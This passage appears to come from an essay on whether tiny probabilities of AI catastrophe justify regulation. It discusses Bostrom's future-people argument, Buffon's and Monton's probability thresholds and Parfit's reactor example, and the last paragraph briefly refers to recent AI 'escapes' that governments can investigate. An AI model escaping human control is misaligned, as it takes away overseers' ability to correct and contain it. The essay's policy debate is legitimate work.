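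The problem is far worse if future people count. Druzin and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that "even a small probability of existential catastrophe could be highly practically significant". Bostrom's reasoning relies heavily on the number of people who may be born. If Earth remains habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, 10¹⁶ people will live. Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion would then save a million expected lives. At the official figure per life, that is worth nearly half of America's annual national income. If only people now living in the United States count, the same reduction is worth about $466,000.

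The Human Rights Committee's general comment mentions future generations in a paragraph on the environment. But treating 10¹⁶ people who may never exist as if each had a claim on today's budget would go much further. A state owes its duty to the people within its jurisdiction, and Bostrom's argument has no such limit. The example of the man with the magic powers shows, however, that this limit is not enough by itself.

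Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men do not worry about it. Bradley Monton defends the same approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), but puts the threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Every justifying cut in the table is smaller than Buffon's threshold but larger than Monton's, so only Buffon's would rule them out. It is hard to see what could settle a disagreement that large.

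Any fixed threshold has another fault, which Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A nuclear reactor might have a thousand parts, each with a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. An engineer who ignored chances that small would ignore every part, and would probably have a catastrophe within three years. AI regulation could fail in the same way. If twenty modest rules each cut the risk by 1 in 50,000, together they cut it by 1 in 2,500, but a government that applied Buffon's threshold to each rule separately would adopt none.

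People who want to ignore tiny chances could reply that they mean the chance of the disaster itself, not the difference a single rule makes to it, which is a more sensible position. A seat belt is very unlikely to save a life on any particular journey, but nobody thinks this is a reason to leave it unfastened, because car crashes are common. If the AI researchers in the survey are even roughly right, the risk from AI is not tiny either, although each measure would reduce it only by a tiny amount.

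But a threshold for the disaster itself would still require a probability that nobody knows. A better legal test would require evidence of the danger before any estimate of its probability. A government can already investigate the recent escapes, and it can make its rules stricter if the evidence gets worse. The man who wrote to the Treasury has offered no evidence, so officials can ignore his letter without first working out the odds.
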